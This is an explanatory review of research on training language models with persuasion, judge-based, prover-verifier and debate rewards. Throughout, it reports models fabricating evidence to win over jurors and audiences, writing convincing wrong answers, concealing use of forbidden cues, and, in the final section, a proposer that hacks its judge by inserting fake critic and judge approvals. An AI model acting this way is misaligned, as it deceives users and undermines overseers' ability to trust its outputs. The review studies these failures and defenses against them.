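Most of Cheng and You's claims are matters of opinion, so a loss of accuracy is hard to detect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave the persuader a source text so that a reader could compare its message with the facts. The model turned Amazon descriptions of electronics products into sales pitches, candidates' biographies into election campaign statements, and news articles into social media posts. Each of these three settings had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

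GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters with different biographies. Each character read two messages about the same product, candidate or event, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the messages. Neither writer could reply to the other, so if one invented a product feature, the other could not object.

El and Zou trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two ways:

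- In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and trained the model to produce both. They discarded the losing message.
- In text feedback, they did the same but also trained the model to predict what each of the 20 characters had written about the two messages. A vote shows only which message won, while the comments may show which parts of it worked.

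They measured success by having each trained model compete with its untrained version before the simulated audience. A gain of 6.3 points means the trained model won 56.3% of the time, rather than the 50% expected from a tie. They measured deception by giving GPT-4o the source text and the message and asking it to flag misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other two settings. They averaged three runs of this check and had people validate its accuracy. The table gives the results for all twelve training runs.

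| Setting | Model | Training method | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
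| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 4.2 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 5.4 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 2.8 | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

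El and Zou's abstract pairs performance gains with increases in harmful behavior, but only its social media figures all come from the same trained model. Those figures are a 7.5% rise in engagement, 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% increase with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3-point gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from Llama after text feedback, when its sales rose by 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The vote gain comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from a Qwen model that gained 2.4 points.

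The percentages are also relative to small starting rates. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more misleading pitches among the 1,024 test products, and the 188.6% rise in disinformation to about 32 more posts containing disinformation per 1,024. Some of the inventions were minor. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description mentioned no material, and another changed a reported death toll of at least 78 to 80. El and Zou had instructed the models to remain truthful.

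Greater success did not always come with more deception. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by more than half after rejection fine-tuning, yet the pitches won almost no extra customers. After training with text feedback, Llama's social media posts became more popular while disinformation fell by more than a quarter. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between success and harmful behavior in eight of ten combinations of model and measure. But each correlation uses only three data points, from the untrained model and its two trained versions. Comparing these versions with the untrained model also doesn't show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much deception fine-tuning adds by itself.

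The gain in persuasion carried over from GPT-4o-mini to people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), human participants said that the trained Llama model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. Some of the gain may simply have come from better writing.

### Prosecuting with a fixed list of evidence

Persuaders made things up much more often when they argued over several turns with a listener that was hard to convince. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of 1,221 trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case has a fixed list of evidence. The persuader plays the prosecutor and seeks a conviction in every case, whatever the evidence supports. It has three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model that gives its probability of conviction after each turn. The reward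 is the increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1,121 cases and tested them on the other 100. They told some jurors to start neutral, at a probability of 0.5, and others to start stubborn, at 0.1. After 100 training steps, both models raised the stubborn juror's probability by 0.86 on average, compared with 0.49 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one before training. The largest possible increase from 0.1 is 0.90, so the trained prosecutors' average was close to the maximum.

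An auditing model then read the transcripts and listed every claim that had no basis in the evidence. With the stubborn juror, the prosecutor made about one such claim per case before training and more than six after. Nearly every case argued to the stubborn juror contained at least one, compared with 73% of cases argued to the neutral juror. The prosecutors also distorted real evidence more often and pressed the juror directly, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Unsupported claims also increased on tasks outside the training data. The 8-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many as before when it had to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to change their diet.

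The auditor and the juror were the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with different instructions. As juror, it was convinced by arguments in which it could find several fabrications as auditor. This suggests that the juror failed less because of its ability than because of its role, since nobody had asked it to check each claim or rewarded it for finding errors. A critic in debate training would be rewarded for finding them.

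#### Honest arguments also worked

Wei and colleagues tested whether persuaders invent evidence because nothing else convinces the listener. In 8,800 transcripts from untrained models, they measured how strongly each of 42 persuasion strategies was associated with a higher final probability of conviction. They adjusted for the model, the prompt and the difficulty of the case, since a strong case is easier to win by any method. Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror's beliefs and false information were among the strategies most closely associated with success, but so were some legitimate ones, including logical argument.

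The reward therefore encouraged the prosecutor both to argue logically and to invent evidence, without favoring either. Wei and colleagues conclude that training could strengthen whichever successful behavior was easiest for the model. The figures are correlations, so they don't prove that a particular piece of invented evidence persuaded the juror.

#### Lying or losing track

An unsupported claim is a lie only if the model can tell that it is unsupported. Wei and colleagues collected 100 invented claims each from the start, middle and end of training. One came from the case of a man accused of murder in 1804, during a panic about a ghost in Hammersmith. The prosecutor claimed that no one reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing.

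The researchers showed these claims and the evidence to the version of the model from each point in training and asked whether the claims were true. They asked once outside the trial and once during it, when a judge interrupts the prosecutor and demands a truthful answer.

Inventions from late in training were easier to recognize, so they had become more blatant. Yet the model became worse at recognizing inventions in the same set of claims as training went on. It also made more mistakes when asked mid-trial, while still playing the prosecutor, than when asked outside the trial. Wei and colleagues infer that some of the inventions were failures to keep track of the evidence rather than deliberate deception. The mid-trial answers support this less strongly than the decline outside the trial does, because a model playing a prosecutor may stand by its story without having lost track of anything.

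Wei and colleagues added a second training objective that taught the model to spot invented claims. The model became almost perfect at this, but it went on using misleading and coercive strategies about as often as before. This suggests that the problem was not only a failure to recognize inventions.

### Putting truth back into the reward

Instructions did little to stop the trained prosecutors from using forbidden strategies. When Wei and colleagues listed these strategies in the prompt, the models used 6% to 14% fewer of them before reinforcement learning began. Fine-tuning on 614 clean transcripts reduced their use by up to 45%. But both effects faded once the models were rewarded only for persuasion. In some transcripts, the model correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its reasoning but still used them in its speech to the juror.

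Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each kind of forbidden strategy in a transcript, so three kinds would cancel the largest possible shift in the stubborn juror's opinion. After 200 steps, this cut the number of forbidden strategies per case by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. Persuasion still improved by 27% and 26%, though much less than without the penalty. The best compromise combined the penalty with starting from clean transcripts written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model. This cut forbidden strategies by 72% and 61% and improved persuasion by 31% and 49%.

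The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced false or distorted evidence, but such evidence is the more serious problem if persuasion is supposed to lead to sound reasoning. The same auditor model assigned the penalties and measured the improvement, so some of the improvement could reflect strategies that the auditor no longer detected. Measuring it with an auditor from another model family would be a better test.

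A reward based on the right answer can still be flawed. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The judge, a model of the same kind, saw the person's real reply. It scored the prediction from 0 to 1 for similarity in meaning and from 0 to 1 for including all the relevant information, for a maximum reward of 2. One version of the model could write out its reasoning before replying, and the other had to reply directly.

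The reward climbed to about 1.8 with reasoning and 1.4 without it, but the model became worse at predicting what people say. Gandhi and colleagues measured the average log-probability it assigned to real replies, where closer to zero is better. This fell from −3.56 before training to −10.2 with reasoning and −4.4 without it. Two human annotators also compared the model's replies with real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which. They preferred the untrained model's reply 36.5% of the time and never preferred one from either judge-trained version.

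The trained models became wordy and quick to agree, and they packed in details that no one would mention in conversation. These replies satisfied a judge that looked for matching content, since the completeness criterion didn't penalize extra material. Reasoning made the problem worse by helping the model please the judge. It helped the model predict people when Gandhi and colleagues removed the judge and rewarded reasoning for making the real reply more probable. The log-probability improved to −1.24, and annotators preferred the model's reply almost half the time.

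*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) isolates the effect of an evaluator's mistakes more cleanly by training the same model separately against an exact checker and several deliberately weakened versions of it. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on the exact check. Training on the exact score for 150 steps raised this to an average of 0.871 on new test items. Training on one weakened version raised the score from that checker to 0.940, but the exact score fell to 0.667. Another version rewarded only recall and didn't penalize unnecessary material. Training on it led to a score of 0.974 from that checker and an exact score of 0.692, and the model's citations rose from 6.1 to 7.4 per response.

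The comparison in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* shows that the same training can improve or damage a model's work depending on what the evaluator overlooks, although the paper's checkers can't be persuaded as a listener can. One kind of flaw did no harm, but the work suffered when evaluators gave too much credit for something the model could easily learn to do. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a policy may never exploit a bias if it rarely produces the behavior the bias favors.

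### How far the evidence reaches

In these experiments, truthfulness fell most where the reward gave it no weight. El and Zou's audience chose the message it preferred, and in Wei and colleagues' experiment the prosecutor's reward rose with the juror's probability of conviction. Accuracy helped a persuader only when it was also convincing. Invented evidence became more common under these conditions, which shows that pressure to persuade can lead a model to fabricate even when it has instructions to be truthful and legitimate arguments that would also work.

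Other methods based on persuasion may have different effects. The prosecutor had to argue for conviction, and the salesman had to sell the product he was given. In single-persuader training on mathematics, by contrast, the model chooses its own answer and may persuade the evaluator most easily with the right one. The effect of training on human approval depends on what people notice and how much time they have to check. The number of lies in a sales pitch is therefore a poor guide to what methods like these will produce.

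## Training explanations that a listener must use

In the sales and courtroom experiments, the listeners only had to form an opinion. Other researchers give the listener a task, such as checking an answer or solving a problem. The table compares three rewards for explanations and how a model can game them.

| What earns the reward | Need for ground truth | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|
| The listener finds the explanation convincing | None | Write a plausible case for a wrong answer, or hide how it reached the answer |
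| The listener can verify the answer from the explanation | Correct answers, to train a reliable verifier | Make errors the verifier can't detect, or restate the question and answer without any reasoning |
| A student model solves the problem better after reading the explanation | The correct answer or a full solution | Give the answer away |

An explanation can be bad because its argument is invalid or, separately, because it misreports how the model reached the answer. For example, a pupil who copies an answer from the back of the book and then writes a correct proof has given a sound argument but a false account of where the answer came from.

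### When the explanation only has to convince

Rewarding a model for a judge's approval favors sound explanations only if explanations help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations do this, using questions about medical images, charts and photographs, in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They showed 14 judge models the same 180 answers, 96 of them wrong, with and without an explanation. The judges could see the image but had no reference answer.

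The judges rejected fewer answers, both wrong and right, when the answers came with explanations. On average, they rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation, 29.7% with a plain justification, and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning. For right answers, the rates were 23.3%, 12.6%, and 11.7%. The two changes nearly canceled out, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points from 58.3%.

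Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its readiness to accept. They calculated

ability = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

strictness = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With a plain justification, the average rates above imply that strictness fell from about −0.46 to −0.84, while ability hardly changed (0.54 to 0.61). The explanations made the judges more lenient without making them clearly better or worse at telling the answers apart.

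The judges responded to support for the particular answer. Generic text made them slightly stricter, and reasoning taken from a different question made them much stricter. Deliberate persuasion, using 41 techniques, worked no better on average than a plain justification. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they read explanations. But even on easy questions, which judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time on their own, persuasive explanations lowered their rejection of deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

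Cai and colleagues did not train a model on these verdicts. If the judge became equally lenient toward every explanation, GRPO would not push the model in any direction, because it compares each response only with others to the same question. Training would become harmful if some explanations of wrong answers swayed the judge more than others. The 41 techniques swayed the judge about as much as plain justifications did, but a model in training can try far more than 41 approaches.

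### Why fabricated reasons can earn more

A judge that reads only the text can't tell whether an explanation describes what led the model to its answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied the consequences by giving Llama-3.1-8B information it was told not to use. In one task, an algebra prompt included a "math book" containing the solution. In the other, the model had to choose "his" or "her" for a person whose profession might suggest a stereotype.

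The untrained model used the forbidden solutions. It was 18.1 percentage points more accurate when the book contained the correct solution, but the share of explanations that mentioned using the book rose by only 1.6 points. Ferreira and colleagues then scored responses with reward models, which other developers had trained to predict human preferences. These reward models gave correct answers high scores if the explanation didn't mention the book and lower scores if it did. A model could therefore score higher by copying the answer and presenting it as its own work.

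When the researchers sampled 16 responses per problem and kept the one that the larger reward model preferred, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, and admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Much of this improvement was legitimate, because accuracy also rose when the book didn't contain the solution. The advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. The pronoun task gives clearer evidence of harm, because the same procedure raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4% and increased the effect of naming the profession from 7.6 points to 20.9.

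#### Showing the reward model what drove the answer

Ferreira and colleagues tried to give the reward model the missing information. They removed the forbidden cue from the prompt and had the model answer again. If its answer changed, they took this as evidence that the cue had caused the original answer, and added a sentence to the original response saying that the model had used the cue. The reward model then scored the response with this sentence included.

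They tested two rules for adding the sentence. Under the first, they added it whenever the answer changed. Under the second, they added it only when the answer changed from one that matched the cue to one that didn't. Applying the second rule to the algebra problems required knowing the correct answer. They then used direct preference optimization to train the language model to prefer the highest-scoring of ten responses to the lowest-scoring one. The table shows the percentage of test questions on which the model gave the cued answer only when the cue was present, without acknowledging that it had used the cue.

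| Training | Algebra, 8B reward model | Algebra, 27B reward model | Pronouns, 8B reward model | Pronouns, 27B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward | 25.7 | 27.2 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| Admission added if the answer changed | 24.5 | 28.3 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Admission added if the answer also matched the cue | 22.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 12.3 |

The admissions helped substantially with pronouns but only a little with algebra. Under the ordinary reward, the larger reward model raised the rate of fabricated explanations for pronouns by about half, while the smaller one left it almost unchanged.

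The researchers added the admission even if the model had already been honest about using the cue. This penalizes using the cue but gives the model no particular reason to disclose it, so the method may make explanations more faithful mainly by getting the model to use the cue less. The method also requires knowing in advance which part of the prompt might improperly influence the model and how to remove it. Ferreira and colleagues consider the need for good altered prompts a core challenge.

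### Prover-verifier games

Another approach is to train the listener to check. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a game in which a powerful prover always argues for the same answer, whether or not it is true. A weaker verifier earns reward for correct answers, so it can benefit from the prover's help only if it learns to check the prover's arguments.

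In one experiment, the prover saw a grid of red and blue squares with a plus sign somewhere in it. The verifier had to identify the color of the plus but could look at only part of the grid. The prover learned to send a location, and the verifier learned to look there and accept the prover's claim only if it found a plus of the claimed color. When the claim was false, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch available, but the verifier still rejected the claim.

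Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and continued to train the prover against it. The verifier still rejected almost every false claim, whereas a verifier trained with a prover that always shared its goal accepted all of them. During training, that second verifier could rely on the prover's messages without checking them, which stopped working once the prover was trained to mislead it.

In theory, the game's equilibrium gives a reliable proof system if the verifier commits to a way of checking before it sees the problem and the prover then adapts. But if the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the answer, a failure Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

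#### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, adapted the game to language models at OpenAI. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers and had one model play two kinds of prover. Each round went as follows:

1. The researchers trained a small verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training examples came from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
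2. They trained the prover with reinforcement learning, assigning it a role at random for each problem. The helpful prover had to write correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and the sneaky prover had to write convincing solutions with wrong answers.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and began the next round with both models reset to their original weights.

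The reward that worked best prioritized convincing the verifier over playing the assigned role. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with verifier scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for an average of 2. The two below average each get −1, even if they are correct. The other two get their distance from the average, positive if the answer is correct and negative if it is wrong. If the solution scoring 4 is wrong and the one scoring 3 is correct, their rewards are −2 and +1, so the most convincing error gets the largest penalty.

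Kirchner and colleagues also tried applying the same penalty to every solution whose correctness didn't match its prover's role, but training went less well. They suspect that the two provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, and newly trained sneaky provers needed more training steps to find a weakness. But training became unstable when the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

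#### The effect on people

Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. Training the prover only to get the right answer made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. But over rounds of the game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were correct.

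The contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. Training against a small verifier thus seems to have taught one model to write either proofs that people can check or errors that people miss, depending on its assigned role.

Kirchner and colleagues also ran the game without roles, rewarding the prover only with the verifier's score, whether or not its answer was correct. This is single-persuader training with a judge that improves between rounds. Early on, the prover learned to satisfy the verifier with wrong answers, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on these failures made it harder to exploit, and some verifiers eventually withstood 8,000 steps of training. But the pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions. The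 retraining also used the known answers, so the method still needed ground truth to train the verifier.

#### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues called this gap the legibility tax and suggested that it might shrink if one model solved the problem and another wrote the explanation.

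Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for correctness, then froze it. A helpful translator rewrote the solver's solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them, but it had to keep the solver's answers. It received more reward for convincing the verifier if the answer was correct and lost reward for doing so if it was wrong. A sneaky translator, which had access to the correct answer, wrote convincing arguments for wrong ones.

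The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy was 56.9%, close to the solver's 57.0%. The researchers' version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3% accuracy. They acknowledge that this comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the prover in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Because the translator starts from a finished solution, its text can be a valid proof but is not the reasoning that produced the answer.

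Other follow-ups turn the single written proof into a dialogue. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a prover answers science questions by breaking its reasoning into separate claims, then defends whichever one the verifier challenges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) presents a formal model in which the verifier can choose its challenges at random and keeps a record that the prover can't see. This gives the prover less opportunity to prepare, because it can't predict the next question.

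### Explanations that teach a student

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) presents a method, developed at Sakana AI, for training a teacher model to explain answers without having to discover them. The teacher, which has 7 billion parameters, receives a problem with its full solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. A student model then reads the problem and the explanation, and a program measures the probability the student assigns to the known solution.

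With this reward alone, the teacher could simply write out the solution, which the student would then find very probable. Cetin and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

reward = student's log-probability of the solution − λ × (divergence between teacher and student on the explanation)

The divergence compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each next word of the explanation. The teacher's probabilities take the solution into account, while the student's depend only on the problem and the explanation so far. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

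For example, one problem asks for the range of x⁴ + 4x² + 4 when x is at least zero. If the explanation opens with "the range starts at 4", the teacher can predict that statement because it has seen the solution, but the student can't, so the penalty is large. If the teacher first explains that x⁴ and 4x² are never negative and are both zero at x = 0, the student can predict the statement too. Both parts of the reward combine an average over all words with the worst single value, so the teacher can't hide one unexplained leap in a long explanation.

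The researchers then trained new students on the explanations and tested them on mathematics and science questions. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 49.5%, compared with 46.6% for one trained on edited reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and 39.2% before training. For 32-billion-parameter students, the lead over the DeepSeek-R1 method was smaller, 73.2% to 71.5%. On the competition mathematics test, each lead was one problem out of 30.

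These students had to solve new problems without the teacher's help. Their results are stronger evidence that the explanations were useful than a listener's approval would be, but they are still weak evidence that every step was valid. Cetin and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that, when a model learns from another's reasoning, the structure and format of that reasoning may matter more than its correctness. Their reward also doesn't depend on whether the supplied solution is correct, so a teacher given a wrong solution would be rewarded for making the error seem natural. A valid step that the student finds surprising incurs the same kind of penalty as a leaked answer.

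### Whether the reasoning is complete, and whether the model uses it

Developers who have the correct answers could reward models for reaching them and hope that good reasoning follows. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by training small models with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem. They took two measurements before and after training.

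The first, sufficiency, tests whether a reader can get an answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the model's answer from its reasoning and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't. The test is lenient because reasoning can omit steps or lead to a wrong answer and still score 1.

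The second, causal importance, tests whether the model's answer depends on its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each word or word fragment and measure how probable the model then finds its final answer:

causal importance = average over all cut-off points of JS(pₖ, p)

Here pₖ is the probability of the answer after the first k pieces of text, p is its probability after the full reasoning, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two are equal. A score near 0 means the model had effectively chosen its answer before it began to write.

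For the main model, Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, models trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well as those trained to reason first. Rewarding correct answers on those tasks had improved the answers, but the accompanying text contributed little to them.

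Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise low causal importance and sufficiency. The first, tested on eight of the tasks with the lowest scores, was to train the model to imitate 64 explanations by o3-mini, a stronger model, before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, causal importance reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency reached about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. The second was to add either measurement to the reward for correct answers. Raising one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same.

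A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, which would make the question redundant for the reader. Yu and colleagues checked for this by also removing paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. A model could in principle also score well on causal importance by not committing to an answer until the last line, because the calculation doesn't delete the answer from the reasoning.

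### From correct answers to sound reasoning

None of these rewards directly measures whether each step is valid. The pupil who crosses out the sixes in 16/64 gets the right answer, so Kirchner and colleagues' verifier would learn to score the solution highly. A student model could follow the explanation to the known answer, and a reader could recover that answer from the reasoning. The reasoning would also be causally important, because the pupil did use the method to get the answer.

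The prover-verifier game can still discourage such methods over many problems. Crossing out digits gives the wrong answer for most fractions, and a sneaky prover would use it there. The same step would then appear in many wrong solutions, and the verifier would learn to give solutions that use it lower scores, which would reward the helpful prover for using a better method. A student trained on the method would also fail on new fractions, but this wouldn't lower the teacher's reward, which depends only on the problem being explained.

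The prover-verifier game is therefore the most closely connected to sound reasoning, while a student-based reward mainly measures how easily a student can follow an explanation to a given solution. Sufficiency measures whether the reasoning is complete enough to use, and causal importance measures whether the model relied on it. But the prover-verifier game depends on knowing which solutions are wrong, and debate training tries to replace that knowledge with a critic.

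## Google DeepMind's experiment with a trained critic

Kirchner and colleagues needed correct answers to train their verifier. Kenton and colleagues leave the judge unchanged and train a critic instead, so the reward doesn't depend on correct answers. In earlier debate training, researchers assigned the sides, and each debater had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In this experiment, the proposer defends whatever answer it has reached, and the critic always argues against it.

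### Models, problems and rules

Every training run started from the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The problems came from a proprietary dataset and resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. The team set aside a random half for validation, and the accuracy figures below are for that half.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below this level but soon overtook the judge. Kenton and colleagues wanted the policy to outperform the judge because they think developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next. They also wanted problems that the policy had not yet mastered, unlike those in a concurrent debate experiment by another group.

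They compared four ways of training the model:

- In the single-persuader baseline, the judge casts its eight votes on the solution alone.
- In a two-turn debate, the critic reads the solution and writes a critique before the judge votes. The proposer earns the share of votes in its favor and the critic earns the rest.
- In a three-turn debate, the proposer also writes a rebuttal, which earns the same reward as its solution.
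- RLVR gives a rough upper limit for the other methods.

The prompts call the proposer Alice and the critic Bob. The proposer's prompt warns that Bob will look for any error and that the judge may be less capable than the proposer. In debates, the judge's prompt tells it to ignore persuasive language and to remember that Bob has instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions.

Kenton and colleagues wrote two main prompts for the critic. One tells it to act as an "Honest Broker", confirming the solution if it is correct and otherwise explaining the single error that changes the answer. The other asks for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. Under this second prompt, a critic that can't find a mistake should point the judge to the part that most needs checking and never suggest the solution is correct.

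Critiques and rebuttals are limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A player that exceeds the limit loses reward in proportion to the excess. The limit doesn't apply to the solution or to either player's hidden reasoning.

One model learns to write both solutions and critiques at the same time. For each problem, a program picks a turn at random and generates any earlier turns only once. It then samples several versions of the chosen turn and continues each debate to a verdict. If it picks the critique, for example, several critiques respond to the same solution, so differences in their rewards mostly reflect the critiques and the randomness of the judge's votes. In a two-turn debate, about half of each batch trains each role.

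### A proposer that wrote its own verdict

Without a critic, accuracy rose briefly and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge's MCC declined steadily as the proposer learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

The proposer had started adding comments on its own solution, written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

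One late solution was to a problem in which a boss puts nine letters, numbered in order, on a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary always types the top letter and has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer correctly allowed for any combination of letters 1 to 7 to remain, and assumed that the secretary would type letter 9 next and then the rest from the top down, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders.

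But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704.

After its derivation, the proposer wrote that Bob could find no flaws and that the judge called the logic clean. No critic took part in this run, though the prompt had told the proposer to expect one. The solution ended with assurances that it was right and several unfinished sentences about being rewarded. In the vote that Kenton and colleagues reproduce, the judge went through the argument, repeated the argument's mistaken assumption and accepted 128 as the answer.

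The researchers associate these habits with high rewards for wrong answers, but this association doesn't show how many wrong verdicts the impersonation caused. Late in training, the impersonation appeared in nearly every solution, right or wrong. Judging the same solutions again without the added comments would separate the effect of the comments from the effect of plausible but faulty mathematics.

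#### Why new problems did not expose the hacking

Developers often test a model on problems it hasn't trained on to see whether it has just memorized the training set. In this experiment, that test would have been falsely reassuring, because the gap between training and validation reward was much smaller with the judge than with RLVR, even when the baseline was hacking the judge.

Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the original problems. Under RLVR, the model learned those problems faster but did worse on new ones, so the gap between the two widened considerably. The gap widened only a little for the lone proposer. This result is the basis for the team's view that tricks generalize better than mathematical skill. A developer who saw the reward rise on both training and new problems might therefore conclude that the model was learning mathematics when it was learning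 to trick the judge.

### How much of the gap debate recovered

Debate training reached a higher peak than the baseline but a lower one than RLVR. The table gives the best validation accuracy for each method, pooled across runs.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single persuader | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

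Kenton and colleagues summarize the improvement as the share of the gap between the baseline and RLVR that debate recovered:

share recovered = (debate − baseline) / (RLVR − baseline) = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The share of the gap that debate recovered is a ratio of two small differences, so small errors can change it considerably. The share would be only 23% if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval. If instead the true peak for RLVR were at the lower end of its interval, debate's two-point improvement would be 66% of the gap. The RLVR figure also comes from a single run.

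The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent, although their correctness depends mainly on how hard the question is.

The way the researchers located the peaks may also favor debate slightly. For each run, they reported the accuracy around the point in training where validation accuracy looked best. Random variation makes some measurements too high, and a run that stays near its peak longer offers more chances to pick one of them.

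### Staying at the peak

Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point improvement less important than the stability of debate training afterwards. The baseline lost accuracy after its peak, while debate training stayed close to its peak accuracy and the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer.

Only someone with the correct answers could have stopped the baseline at its peak of 72.6%, because the reward rises both before and after the peak. A developer training a model to summarize documents would probably train past the peak and end up with a worse model than they would expect from the table. With debate, the developer could train for too long and still keep most of the benefit.

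Debate training may also have held its peak because the proposer changed more slowly than in the baseline. The team cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by three quarters to keep the two players' training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Some of the delay in hacking may come from these slower changes rather than from the critic. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show when hacking would have started at the lower rate.

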